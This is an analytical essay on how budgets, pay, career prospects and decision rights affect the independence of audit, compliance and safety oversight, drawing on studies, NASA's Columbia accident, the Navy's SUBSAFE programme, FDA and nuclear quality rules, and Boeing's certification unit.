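Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees spend a few years before moving into management. The prospect of promotion gives these auditors a reason to please executives, and rules about removing auditors don't change that. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, tested how using internal audit as a training ground interacts with the reporting line. They gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The auditors rated the business risks and recommended for or against the investment.

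When internal audit was a management training ground, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the audit committee. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. Reporting to the audit committee therefore seemed to protect the ratings of the auditors with the most to gain from management. Auditors in a training ground also made more favourable recommendations, as management preferred, whoever received them.

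The researchers were also surprised that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, even though management wanted the investment. This looks a little like what Norman and colleagues found. Rating a risk is a technical judgement, but recommending against the project to the committee takes sides in an open dispute, and auditors may be warier of doing that in front of directors. This explanation is only a guess, and with 79 participants spread over four conditions, the pattern could also be partly chance.

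Giving directors control over internal auditors' promotions does not obviously make the auditors more objective. Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors how far they would resist management's aggressive revenue recognition, the practice of booking sales sooner or more generously than the facts justify. According to Hoos and colleagues' summary, auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective, and giving the board more power over those promotions also reduced objectivity.

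The evidence on career prospects is mixed, though. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, surveyed experienced internal auditors in the United States and India. Contrary to Chacko's expectation, the survey did not find that career auditors judged fraud and control risks more conservatively than auditors on their way to management, whether they reported to the chair of the audit committee or to the finance director.

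If career prospects do matter, they can easily cancel out protection from dismissal, even when nobody threatens or dismisses the officer. In the earlier illustration, a removal rule cut her expected loss from objecting to 1, and she needed only a 5% chance of success. Suppose she also hopes for a management job that she values at 8, and objecting would cut her chance of getting it from 100% to 50%. That adds 4 to her expected loss, bringing it to 5, so she now needs a 25% chance of success, which is more than the 20% she needed with no protection.

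### Whether compliance should report to the general counsel

Many companies place the compliance officer under the general counsel, the head of the legal department, and some give one person both jobs. In the *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the office of the US health department's inspector general, which polices fraud in public health programmes, advises health care companies that the compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial functions. The officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. The guidance is voluntary, but the office has imposed similar terms in settlements. When the drug maker Pfizer settled charges of illegal marketing in 2009, it had to agree that its chief compliance officer would not be subordinate to the general counsel or the finance director.

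The case for separating compliance from the legal department starts from the general counsel's job, which is to defend the company. A compliance officer who discovers that her hospital has billed the government for unnecessary treatments would want to stop the billing, find out how far it went and probably tell the government. The general counsel has to think about what the hospital might later have to hand over in court, and may prefer a narrow inquiry and careful wording. Both may be acting properly. But if she reports to him, his view prevails before the board learns that they disagreed.

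There are some good arguments for having compliance report to the general counsel. The general counsel usually sits in the meetings where executives make big decisions, so a compliance officer who reports there may learn of a plan earlier than one who reports to a board that meets a few times a year. The general counsel also has authority with other executives that a separate compliance head might spend years trying to acquire. In a small company, separate legal and compliance departments may give managers conflicting advice about the same rule, and managers will then follow whichever advice they prefer. Lawyers also owe their duty to the company rather than its chief executive, so a general counsel who sees serious wrongdoing may have a professional obligation to take it to the board.

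Supporters also cite legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. This argument is weaker because a separate compliance officer can ask the legal department to direct a sensitive investigation without otherwise reporting to the general counsel.

Under the US Justice Department's 2023 criteria, prosecutors ask where compliance sits in a company, for example in the legal department or as an independent function that reports to the chief executive or the board. The criteria do not prescribe one arrangement. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance has a direct line to the board, how often it meets the directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. A company could keep compliance in the legal department and still answer these last three questions well.

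For a company that cannot afford two strong departments, the most reasonable compromise is probably for the general counsel to manage the compliance officer day to day, while the board approves her plan, budget and removal and meets her without him. He could comment on her reports but not edit or delay them. A large company that faces frequent investigations has less reason to accept the conflict of interest in this arrangement. The inspector general's version separates her from the lawyers but lets her report to the chief executive, which does little for her if the chief executive is the one who wants the sales.

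### When a board line helps

Directors need time to use what an officer tells them. Aebi and colleagues found that, after controlling for how often the committee met, banks with a separate risk committee did worse in the crisis than banks without one. More frequent meetings were associated with better returns. In their first set of estimates, banks with a risk committee did better than those without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings may only reflect a board that already took risk seriously, but a committee that seldom meets can hardly act on a warning while the decision is still open.

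Directors need to understand how a bank funds itself to tell whether the risk officer or the finance director is right. Yet banks with more directors from banking and insurance did no better in the crisis. In the full sample they did worse, with returns about 4 points lower for every ten percentage points more of such directors. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, and so to take risks that looked profitable at the time. A board like that may understand the risk officer's warning and still decide to keep lending. Reporting to the board gives her leverage over management only if the directors are willing to disagree with management. That is harder when the chief executive chairs their meetings, as he did at about three quarters of the 55 banks for which the researchers had that information.

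Even willing directors need information that management has not selected for them. If the oversight officer says the treasury desk is breaching its limits and the finance director denies it, a board that sees only the finance director's figures has to choose whom to trust. It could instead ask for the underlying records, question the desk's staff or hire an outside reviewer. An officer who knows that the directors will check can also be more candid, because her standing no longer depends on winning an argument with a senior colleague.

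The head of an oversight function should not need management's goodwill for her next job. A company could appoint someone near the end of her career, or bar the head from moving into management for several years after she leaves the post. Either rule shrinks the pool of candidates, and executives may confide less in someone who will never be one of them. These drawbacks are easier to justify for the head than for junior staff, who could still rotate through the function as long as they do not audit the departments they hope to join.

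## Budget, staffing and pay

Directors can act only on what an oversight function finds, and how much it finds depends largely on its budget and staff. An executive who cannot dismiss the chief auditor or edit her reports may still be able to decide how many auditors she has. Without mentioning any audit he dislikes, he can cut every department's budget by 10% and leave her to choose which audits to drop.

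### Four channels of control

Management can influence an oversight function through the timing of its budget as well as the size. A compliance head whose funding comes up for renewal every January has a reason to avoid conflict with management in the months before. If she has to ask for extra money each time she opens an investigation, whoever controls the money learns what she is investigating and can refuse to fund it.

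An oversight function with a large budget can still depend on the people it oversees for staff and tools. A bank's risk managers, for example, may have to value complicated securities with a model that the trading desk built and only the desk's analysts understand. If they doubt a valuation, they have no way to produce a better one. At an AI developer, the scarce resource may be computing power, which is why OpenAI attracted attention in 2023 when it promised one safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured.

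Pay can discourage objections without anyone making a threat. If compliance officers share in a sales bonus, every sale they stop costs them money. The hope of a later job in management can have the same effect.

### How NASA paid for shuttle safety

The space shuttle programme is a well-documented case of a unit paying for its own oversight. The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the physical cause to insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank during launch and breached the left wing, which let in superheated air that melted the wing's structure on the way down. The board concluded that NASA's organisation contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

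Much of the shuttle's safety staff worked for NASA's field centres, such as Johnson Space Center in Houston, and the shuttle programme "bought" their services. The more money a programme had, the more safety work it could buy. The investigators objected that "programs sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The shuttle programme's manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had a safety staff of one. A division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

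NASA had long known about the problem. After three astronauts died in a ground test in 1967, Congress made the agency create separate safety offices, but their funding stayed linked to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that most safety units at Kennedy Space Center reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for launch. The commission wanted an independent safety office with authority across the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters, but safety work elsewhere still depended on programmes and centres for money.

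In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended that NASA fund its safety organisations centrally. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the auditors found that the field centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Most NASA safety managers apparently believed that central funding would secure their independence. NASA did not adopt the recommendation, and the old funding arrangement was still in place when Columbia flew thirteen years later.

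### The requests for pictures of the wing

Engineers saw the foam strike in launch films on 17 January, the day after launch. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces the investigators' account of the flight, says that no camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, another had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The investigators thought that cuts to budgets and camera staff had weakened NASA's ability to film launches.

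The Defense Department might have been able to photograph Columbia in orbit. Its equipment was highly classified and far more capable than NASA's own, as NASA (2013) explains in a teaching case about the accident. NASA employees and contractors made three separate requests for pictures:

- Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the launch films, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson.
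- The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers analysing the strike, had its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, ask his superiors in the engineering department.

On 22 January Hale asked the military to start planning. He had no authorisation from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures.

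Members of the team then heard that NASA would ask for pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". They could not show the need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. Their estimates came from a model that engineers had tested on debris about one four-hundredth the size of the foam. The investigators complained that NASA had made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

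Cost was part of the reason for the refusal. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt the crew's experiments. According to notes the investigators obtained, she said nothing could be done about any damage and the programme "didn't want to spend the resources". She was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if the foam turned out to be a serious problem.

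Safety officials had several chances to press for pictures. Mike Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, raised the matter with a safety official at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. The Johnson official had heard that the strike was within past experience, and O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. A week later Card discussed an offer of military pictures with William Readdy, the head of space flight. Readdy accepted, but only if taking the pictures did not interfere with anything else, and nobody took any.

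### How far money explains the silence

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the safety staff on the teams that handled the foam strike were "largely silent", and that the safety organisation lacked an effective voice because it had no capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. The financial dependence is well established, but its effect on what people said during the two-week flight is harder to prove.

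Some of the evidence points to causes other than dependence on the programme's money. After years of foam strikes that did no serious harm, managers and many engineers had come to see them as a maintenance matter. A safety contractor who had worked on the analysis agreed with its reassuring conclusion, and he may simply have believed it. O'Connor ran the headquarters office, the part of the safety organisation that NASA had tried hardest to make independent. If that dependence had been the only problem, he should have been among those most willing to insist.

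A lack of analysts better explains O'Connor's deference. The safety organisation could not do its own detailed analyses, so its members had to argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information. O'Connor may have deferred because his office could not check the programme's assessment. An independent salary would not have helped him much with that, but a dozen engineers with their own test equipment might have.

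The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledges that NASA had also halted launches in the same programme, sometimes for months, over obvious dangers such as wiring malfunctions and cracked metal parts. Dependence on a programme's money therefore did not prevent every costly safety decision. It probably does the most damage when the danger is ambiguous and somebody has to pay to find out more, as with the foam. Even good pictures might not have saved the crew, because NASA would still have had to attempt a repair or rescue that nobody had prepared.

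### A technical authority with its own money

The investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's entire safety organisation. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained in a news report by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

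The idea came partly from the US Navy, which keeps technical and funding authority over safety matters away from the managers who run its submarine and reactor programmes. Its nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch and had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The rockets it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

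These comparisons are suggestive at best. Commercial rockets may have failed more often because more of them were new designs. The Navy also trained its crews relentlessly, encouraged minority opinions and gave the director of its reactor programme a term of at least eight years, so it is impossible to tell how much of its record came from the way it paid for safety.

A separate budget can also isolate an oversight function. The investigators found that NASA's system safety engineers were already cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. The Navy's reactor programme avoided this by giving responsibility for safety to the engineers who own the technical requirements rather than to a separate safety office. A company that copies only the separate budget could end up with a well-funded department that designers rarely talk to.

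After the Columbia accident, NASA opened an engineering and safety centre that can run its own tests and analyses. Under later NASA rules, technical authorities for engineering, safety and health get their funding independently of the programmes they check. The change took time, and the investigators had asked only for a detailed plan for the new authority before the next flight and annual reports to Congress on its implementation.

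In a status report carried by the space news site SpaceRef, reviewers of NASA's return to flight praised the workforce for its achievements on the individual recommendations. They blamed NASA's leaders for concentrating on the fifteen recommendations that had to be met before the next flight and so missing chances to deal with the "dysfunctional organizational behavior" that outsiders had described for years. The criticism came too early to show whether the separate funding works, but it suggests that an agency can change its budget faster than it can change how its managers behave.

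### What data protection officers report

NASA is an unusual organisation, and one accident shows little about how often oversight staff lack resources. A much broader survey covers data protection officers, and the GDPR requires organisations to give these officers the resources they need to do their jobs.

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities across Europe investigated whether organisations comply with the rules on data protection officers. They received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers in the public and private sectors. The European Data Protection Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) summarises the results. Most officers believed they had the means to do their job. Most also said that they received no instructions on how to do it and that their organisations usually consulted them. They reported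 that their opinions were "followed quite well".

The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources or too little expertise, lacked real independence, or did not report to the highest management. Some organisations had not appointed an officer, although the law required it. The summary gives no percentages for these problems, but the EDPB concluded that "still too many" officers lacked what they needed.

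The encouraging answers are self-reported, so they deserve caution. An officer may be reluctant to tell a regulator that her employer is breaking the law, or may think her budget is adequate because she has never tried to do the work that would use it up. An officer at a small company who reviews contracts one afternoon a week can truthfully report that she keeps up with her work, even if nobody has checked the customer database in years.

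Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that oversight functions are usually severely under-resourced. It covers far more organisations than the accident inquiries, which examine only places where something went badly wrong. A legal duty to provide resources may have helped, but the survey has no comparison group of officers not covered by such a duty.

### Internal audit as a route into management

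The experiments in the previous section suggest that internal auditors who expect to move into management sometimes favour what management wants. Two other studies looked at how using internal audit as a training ground for managers affects actual companies. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (Messier et al., 2011) found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that did this. In an accompanying experiment, external auditors regarded internal auditors in a training ground as less objective but no less competent.

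The higher fees are consistent with external auditors relying less on these internal auditors and checking more themselves. They also show that people with money and reputation at stake take the conflict seriously. However, the fees don't establish that the internal auditors' work was worse, and companies that use internal audit as a training ground may be harder to audit for other reasons.

In *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, Christ and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring the work itself. They found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated staff through internal audit, but also that other controls, such as stronger oversight by the audit committee, could offset the harm. Weaker companies may have been more likely to rotate staff, which could explain the lower quality.

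The main argument for rotating staff through internal audit is that it brings in people who know the business. Someone who has spent four years on a lending desk knows which documents loan officers skip when they are in a hurry, and a career auditor might need months to find out. Managers may also talk more freely to a former colleague, and those who once worked in audit themselves may take its findings more seriously. Rotation also helps with recruitment, since ambitious people may avoid a department with poor career prospects.

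A company can keep most of the benefits of rotating staff through internal audit by having permanent staff lead each audit and decide what goes into the report, while rotating staff contribute their knowledge of the business. The permanent auditors would then need senior posts within audit and salaries comparable to those in management. Otherwise the best of them will leave, and those who stay may depend on the company's goodwill even more than the rotating staff do.

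### Pay and the value of leaving on good terms

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, independently of the results of the business areas they control. A risk manager who oversees property lending therefore cannot earn a bonus that rises with the amount lent. The board's remuneration committee must also directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, which limits a chief executive's ability to punish an objection with a smaller bonus.

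The rule works well against the most direct conflict of interest but leaves others in place. If a bank-wide bonus pool grows with the bank's profits, the risk manager still gains when the property desk has a good year. Paying her for the function's own objectives also requires measurable objectives. A bonus for completing the audit plan on time rewards auditors for not investigating further when they find something odd, and a bonus for each problem found rewards trivial findings. A fixed salary avoids both problems but gives her less reason to work hard.

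Shares create a larger problem because companies often grant them years before the employee owns them outright. Suppose an officer at a fast-growing company would lose unvested shares if she were dismissed, raising L, her loss from dismissal, from 10 to 40. In the earlier illustration, a removal rule cut her chance of dismissal to 0.1 and her threshold for objecting to 5%. With the shares, her expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4. Since she values averting the harm at 20, she now needs a 20% chance of success before objecting. That was her threshold before the rule existed, so the shares have cancelled the effect of the removal protection.

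Banks face a version of this problem because the directive generally requires them to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of senior staff, including heads of control functions, for four years or more. Deferral discourages bankers from taking risks that will go wrong after they have been paid. But it also gives a head of risk who would forfeit the deferred part on dismissal more to lose by objecting.

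Owning shares gives oversight officers a reason to prevent harms that would ruin the company, but much less reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on outsiders. It can also discourage them from objecting to a profitable product, since a delay can reduce the value of their shares straight away. But if the company pays them only in cash while everyone around them is getting rich on shares, it may struggle to hire good people for the role, and their colleagues may take them less seriously.

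A company can remove much of the problem while still paying her in shares. It could let them vest on the original schedule if it dismisses her for any reason other than serious misconduct. The board or a court, not the chief executive, would decide whether the misconduct occurred. In the illustration, this would bring L back down to about 10 and her threshold to about 5%. She would still have a financial interest in the product she might need to delay, so it would be safer to pay most of her compensation in cash or shares in a broad market fund.

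## Vetoes, joint sign-off and the power to stop work

An oversight officer with a secure job, access to the board and a good budget may still only be able to advise. Her decision rights determine whether management can go ahead without her. These rights range from hearing about a plan to halting work already under way.

### The ladder of decision rights

| Right | Who has to act | What happens if the officer stays silent | Who can go against her |
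|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Management tells her, and she objects on her own initiative | The plan goes ahead | Any manager, since nobody needs her view |
| To be consulted | Management asks for her view before deciding | The plan goes ahead after a deadline | The manager who asked |
| To recommend | She submits a formal recommendation before the decision | The decision waits, if the rules require a recommendation | The decision-maker, usually on the record |
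| To co-sign | Management obtains her signature | The plan stops | A higher authority, if the rules name one |
| To veto | She blocks the plan | The plan goes ahead | A higher authority, if the rules name one |
| To stop work | She interrupts work under way | The work continues | Whoever may order a restart |

Suppose a safety engineer at a chemical plant doubts that two relief valves will hold, and the plant manager wants to restart on Monday. If he only has to inform or consult her, he can restart despite her doubts. If she formally recommends against it, he can still restart, but the record will look bad for him if a valve fails. If he needs her signature, he has to persuade her or get someone more senior to overrule her.

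A co-signature rule and a veto have different effects when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a plant is due to start on Monday and an engineer hasn't had time to inspect the valves. If her co-signature is required, the plant stays shut until she signs, but if she only has a veto, it starts unless she objects. An overworked or frightened officer may therefore have more leverage with a co-signature than with a veto. NASA's engineers were in a worse position during Columbia's last flight, because they had to prove a need for pictures of the shuttle before anyone would ask for them.

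Override rights can undo much of this. If the chief executive can set aside the engineer's refusal whenever he likes, her co-signature is little more than a recommendation, though he must put his name to the decision. An override that only the board can use protects her better. Managers can also avoid the sign-off without an override if they are allowed to decide when the rule applies, for example by relabelling the restart as a "maintenance test".

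AI developers use some of these rights too. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make certain decisions jointly, which is a form of co-signature. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board reviews some AI models before release.

### What a second signature adds

An illustrative calculation shows why it matters who the second signatory is. Suppose two signatories each approve 30% of unsafe releases and block 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of unsafe releases and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe ones, so together they block 19% of safe releases. Requiring the second signature cuts the unsafe releases that get through by more than two thirds but nearly doubles the number of safe releases blocked.

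The benefit shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

share of unsafe releases passed = 0.09 + 0.21r

share of safe releases blocked = 0.19 − 0.09r

The pair passes 19.5% of unsafe releases when r is 0.5. When r is 1, it passes 30%, the same as one signatory would alone.

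Two people who both own shares that will rise on launch day are likely to have a high r, because both are inclined to believe the same reassuring test result. Two people who read the same briefing are also likely to have a high r. The headquarters safety official who deferred to shuttle management over the foam strike had no analysis of his own, so his agreement added almost nothing to management's judgment. Pressure to launch can also make each signatory more likely to miss a problem. If each misses half of all unsafe releases, together they approve 25% of them even when their errors are independent.

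### The quality unit at drug manufacturers

The federal rule 21 CFR 211.22 (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*) requires American drug makers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects procedures that affect a drug's quality, and it must have adequate laboratories available for testing.

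A related rule requires the unit to review and approve a batch's production records before the company releases the batch, as *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) explains. A batch therefore stays in the warehouse if the unit does nothing. Section 211.22 gives management no right to overrule a rejection, but it does not protect the head of the unit from dismissal or a smaller bonus.

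Paragraph (d) of this rule requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and to follow them. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors cite it more often than any other drug manufacturing requirement. *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists 184 citations in fiscal year 2024, against 116 for the next most cited requirement. *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* (GMP Insiders) counts 243 citations out of 2,837, or 8.6%, for fiscal year 2025.

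That increase of about a third probably doesn't mean quality units got worse. The FDA also carried out 28% more drug quality inspections, 1,248 compared with 972, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The two sets of figures may not cover the same inspections, and FDA's *Inspection Observations* says the citation data leave out reports that inspectors prepared manually.

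A citation under paragraph (d) is also weak evidence about leverage, since a company can violate that paragraph by failing to update a document. Warning letters, which the FDA sends for significant violations, are better evidence. Pazhayattil and colleagues reviewed 85 letters posted in 2025 and counted 54 citations for weaknesses in the quality unit's authority and responsibilities. One letter can contain several such citations, and companies that receive warning letters are not typical, so the count cannot show how often managers get around a quality unit.

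When some tablets at Wittman Pharma changed colour, management bypassed the quality unit and downgraded the problem to "minor", which removed the need to look for its root cause, according to *Management circumvents Quality Department in Deviation Classification*, a summary of the FDA's warning letter. The unit still had the legal right to reject the tablets, but without a proper investigation it had less reason to do so.

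A veto also fails when the officer who holds it doesn't hear about a problem, which may have happened at K.C. Pharmaceuticals. The company failed three test runs of its sterile filling process in 2024 and kept making and releasing sterile drugs, according to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-112* (2026). In such a test, a company fills containers with a liquid in which microbes would grow, to check that its process keeps them out. The company later promised to recall batches, improve how its quality unit escalates problems, and have a consultant oversee the unit for six months. The promise about escalation suggests that news of the failures may not have reached somebody who would have stopped production.

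The FDA's powers make the quality unit's refusal harder to ignore. Drugs from a factory that violates the manufacturing rules are legally "adulterated", even if nobody finds a defect in them. A quality manager who rejects a batch can therefore tell the sales director that shipping it would put the company in legal trouble, instead of relying on her own opinion.

### Quality assurance at nuclear plants

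The main quality rule for American nuclear plants gives quality staff weaker formal rights. The first criterion of Appendix B to 10 CFR 50, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires that they have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, to "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions", and to verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must also have direct access to the levels of management they need, and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The criterion does not mention stopping work. If an inspector finds a bad weld and recommends a repair, the criterion leaves the decision to management.

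Another part of the appendix provides for a stronger control, the "hold point", at which work must stop until the plant's designated representative consents to it continuing. An obvious place for one is just before workers pour concrete over steel reinforcement, because the steel is hard to inspect afterwards. The appendix requires the plant to document any hold points it requires, but doesn't specify which jobs need them.

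The industry standard NQA-1 goes further, according to a comparison by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors. It lets quality staff make sure that further processing, installation or use of a defective item is controlled until someone has properly dealt with the defect, which is fairly close to a power to stop work on the item.

Stronger rights to stop work might not have prevented the nuclear industry's worst construction problems. Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study those problems, and NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* summarises the conclusion. The root cause was that some utilities' managements failed to control all aspects of their projects, and the NRC had not adequately screened applicants for their ability to do so. An inspector at such a site could have stopped bad welds without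 fixing the way the project was managed. Still, a hold point would have kept some of the bad work from being covered with concrete.

### Three authorities for submarine safety

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Thresher's last shipyard visit shows the weakness of a right to inspect without the power to delay work. Inspectors were allowed to test the ship's silver-brazed pipe joints only if testing did not delay the ship. They tested 145 of roughly 3,000 and found that 14% were substandard. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that if the other joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard ones. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room.

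SUBSAFE reversed the burden of proof by requiring written evidence that workers did each safety-critical job on a submarine correctly. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify the submarine without that evidence, even if skilled workers did the job perfectly. A joint that nobody had time to test would therefore delay certification.

Three organisationally independent authorities take part in certification:

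- The programme manager builds or maintains the submarine and handles its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides on any exceptions.
- The submarine safety and quality assurance office audits whether everyone has followed the requirements.

The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two present and in agreement. Any of them can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. A programme manager who wants to use a non-standard part to save a month cannot approve it himself and has to ask the technical authority, which is not responsible for his schedule.

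Critical decisions in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme also require the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). With the illustrative error rates, three independent checkers would pass only 2.7% of unsafe submarines, but they would also wrongly hold up 27% of safe ones. The Navy accepts such delays partly because it expects pressure to approve submarines too easily. In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea lists the great pressure of cost and schedule among the reasons for investing so much in verification.

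From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen more by 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost only one, Scorpion, in 1968, and SUBSAFE had not certified that submarine. No certified submarine sank in the programme's first fifty years, according to the memorial site Thresher Base.

Such a large drop is unlikely to be luck, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the separate authorities. Submarines changed enormously after 1915, and SUBSAFE also brought stricter designs, better control of materials and annual training. The safety and quality assurance office became an independent organisation only in 1985, and no certified submarine had sunk in the 22 years before that either.

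Reviews in the mid-1980s also found that people in the programme had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. An independent safety office is a sensible response, but its staff can grow complacent too. If all three authorities relax after twenty years without an accident, they become more likely to miss the same errors, and requiring three signatures may catch few more errors than requiring one. *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) still listed complacency among the programme's challenges half a century after Thresher sank.

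### Boeing's certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, delegates some of its certification work to a unit of Boeing employees. A member of the unit who refuses to sign off an aircraft is using the FAA's authority, which gives her an unusually strong formal position. But her colleagues may be waiting to deliver the aircraft, and Boeing decides whether to promote her.

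In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had pressured workers to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. It also alleged that after a manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing retaliated by refusing to interview this "highly qualified manager" for a promotion, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). A rule that protected the manager only from dismissal would not have covered the refusal to interview.

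Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases of alleged undue pressure, one of which also concerned the improper structure of the certification unit (FAA, 2021). The FAA imposed a further $5.4 million in penalties because Boeing had missed targets in a 2015 agreement to improve its compliance and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Congress had already passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which allows larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on certification staff.

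Between September 2023 and February 2024, according to the FAA (2025), a Boeing employee outside the unit still pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA proposed fines totalling $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for this and many other violations, including some related to the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024.

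These fines are small next to the price of an airliner. Any penalty would come years later and the company would pay it, so a manager facing a late delivery has little personal reason to hold back. In the earlier inequality, q is high because the member has real power to avert the harm, but Boeing still controls much of what she could lose.

Enforcement cases make such pressure look more successful than it is, because nobody reports the refusals that managers accept. In the latest case, the member had judged the aircraft non-compliant, and the FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member signed under the pressure. The cases show that employers keep their power over employees who hold authority delegated by a regulator, and that the problem persisted three years after the reform despite larger penalties.

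### When a risk manager cannot restrain traders

A veto can also fail without anyone threatening its holder. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who picks an investment and a risk manager who approves or rejects it.

The trader chooses between two assets that are worth the same on average. The riskier one pays more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. She earns a bonus on a success and nothing on a failure, so she prefers the riskier asset. Before she chooses, everyone sees a signal, such as a market forecast, about which asset will succeed. The signal is right with probability a, which is more than half. After she chooses, the risk manager learns the cost of the capital the investment would use, and approves the investment if his own expected reward exceeds that cost.

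The trader faces temptation when the signal favours the safer asset. She still picks that asset if

a × A<sub>s</sub> × g<sub>s</sub> > (1 − a) × A<sub>r</sub> × g<sub>r</sub>

where A<sub>s</sub> and A<sub>r</sub> are the chances that the risk manager approves the safer and the riskier asset, and g<sub>s</sub> and g<sub>r</sub> are her bonuses if they succeed. Unless the riskier asset pays him much more, the risk manager is less likely to approve it, because it will probably fail and earn him nothing. The trader anticipates this, so his veto can change her proposal without his ever using it.

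As a hypothetical example, suppose the signal is right 60% of the time, the risk manager earns the same from either asset's success, and his chance of approving an asset is proportional to his expected reward. He is then 1.5 times as likely to approve the safer asset, which is also 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The trader therefore picks the safer asset as long as her bonus from the riskier one would be less than 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) times as large. Without a risk manager, she would pick the safer asset only if that bonus were less than 1.5 times as large.

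If the riskier asset's bonus is twice the safer asset's, the trader proposes the safer asset because the risk manager might reject the riskier one. If the bank raises the bonus to 2.5 times, she proposes the riskier asset even though he will reject it more often. The risk manager is as independent as before, but he no longer changes her choice. The same thing can happen if the risky assets become riskier, since a larger possible gain brings a larger bonus.

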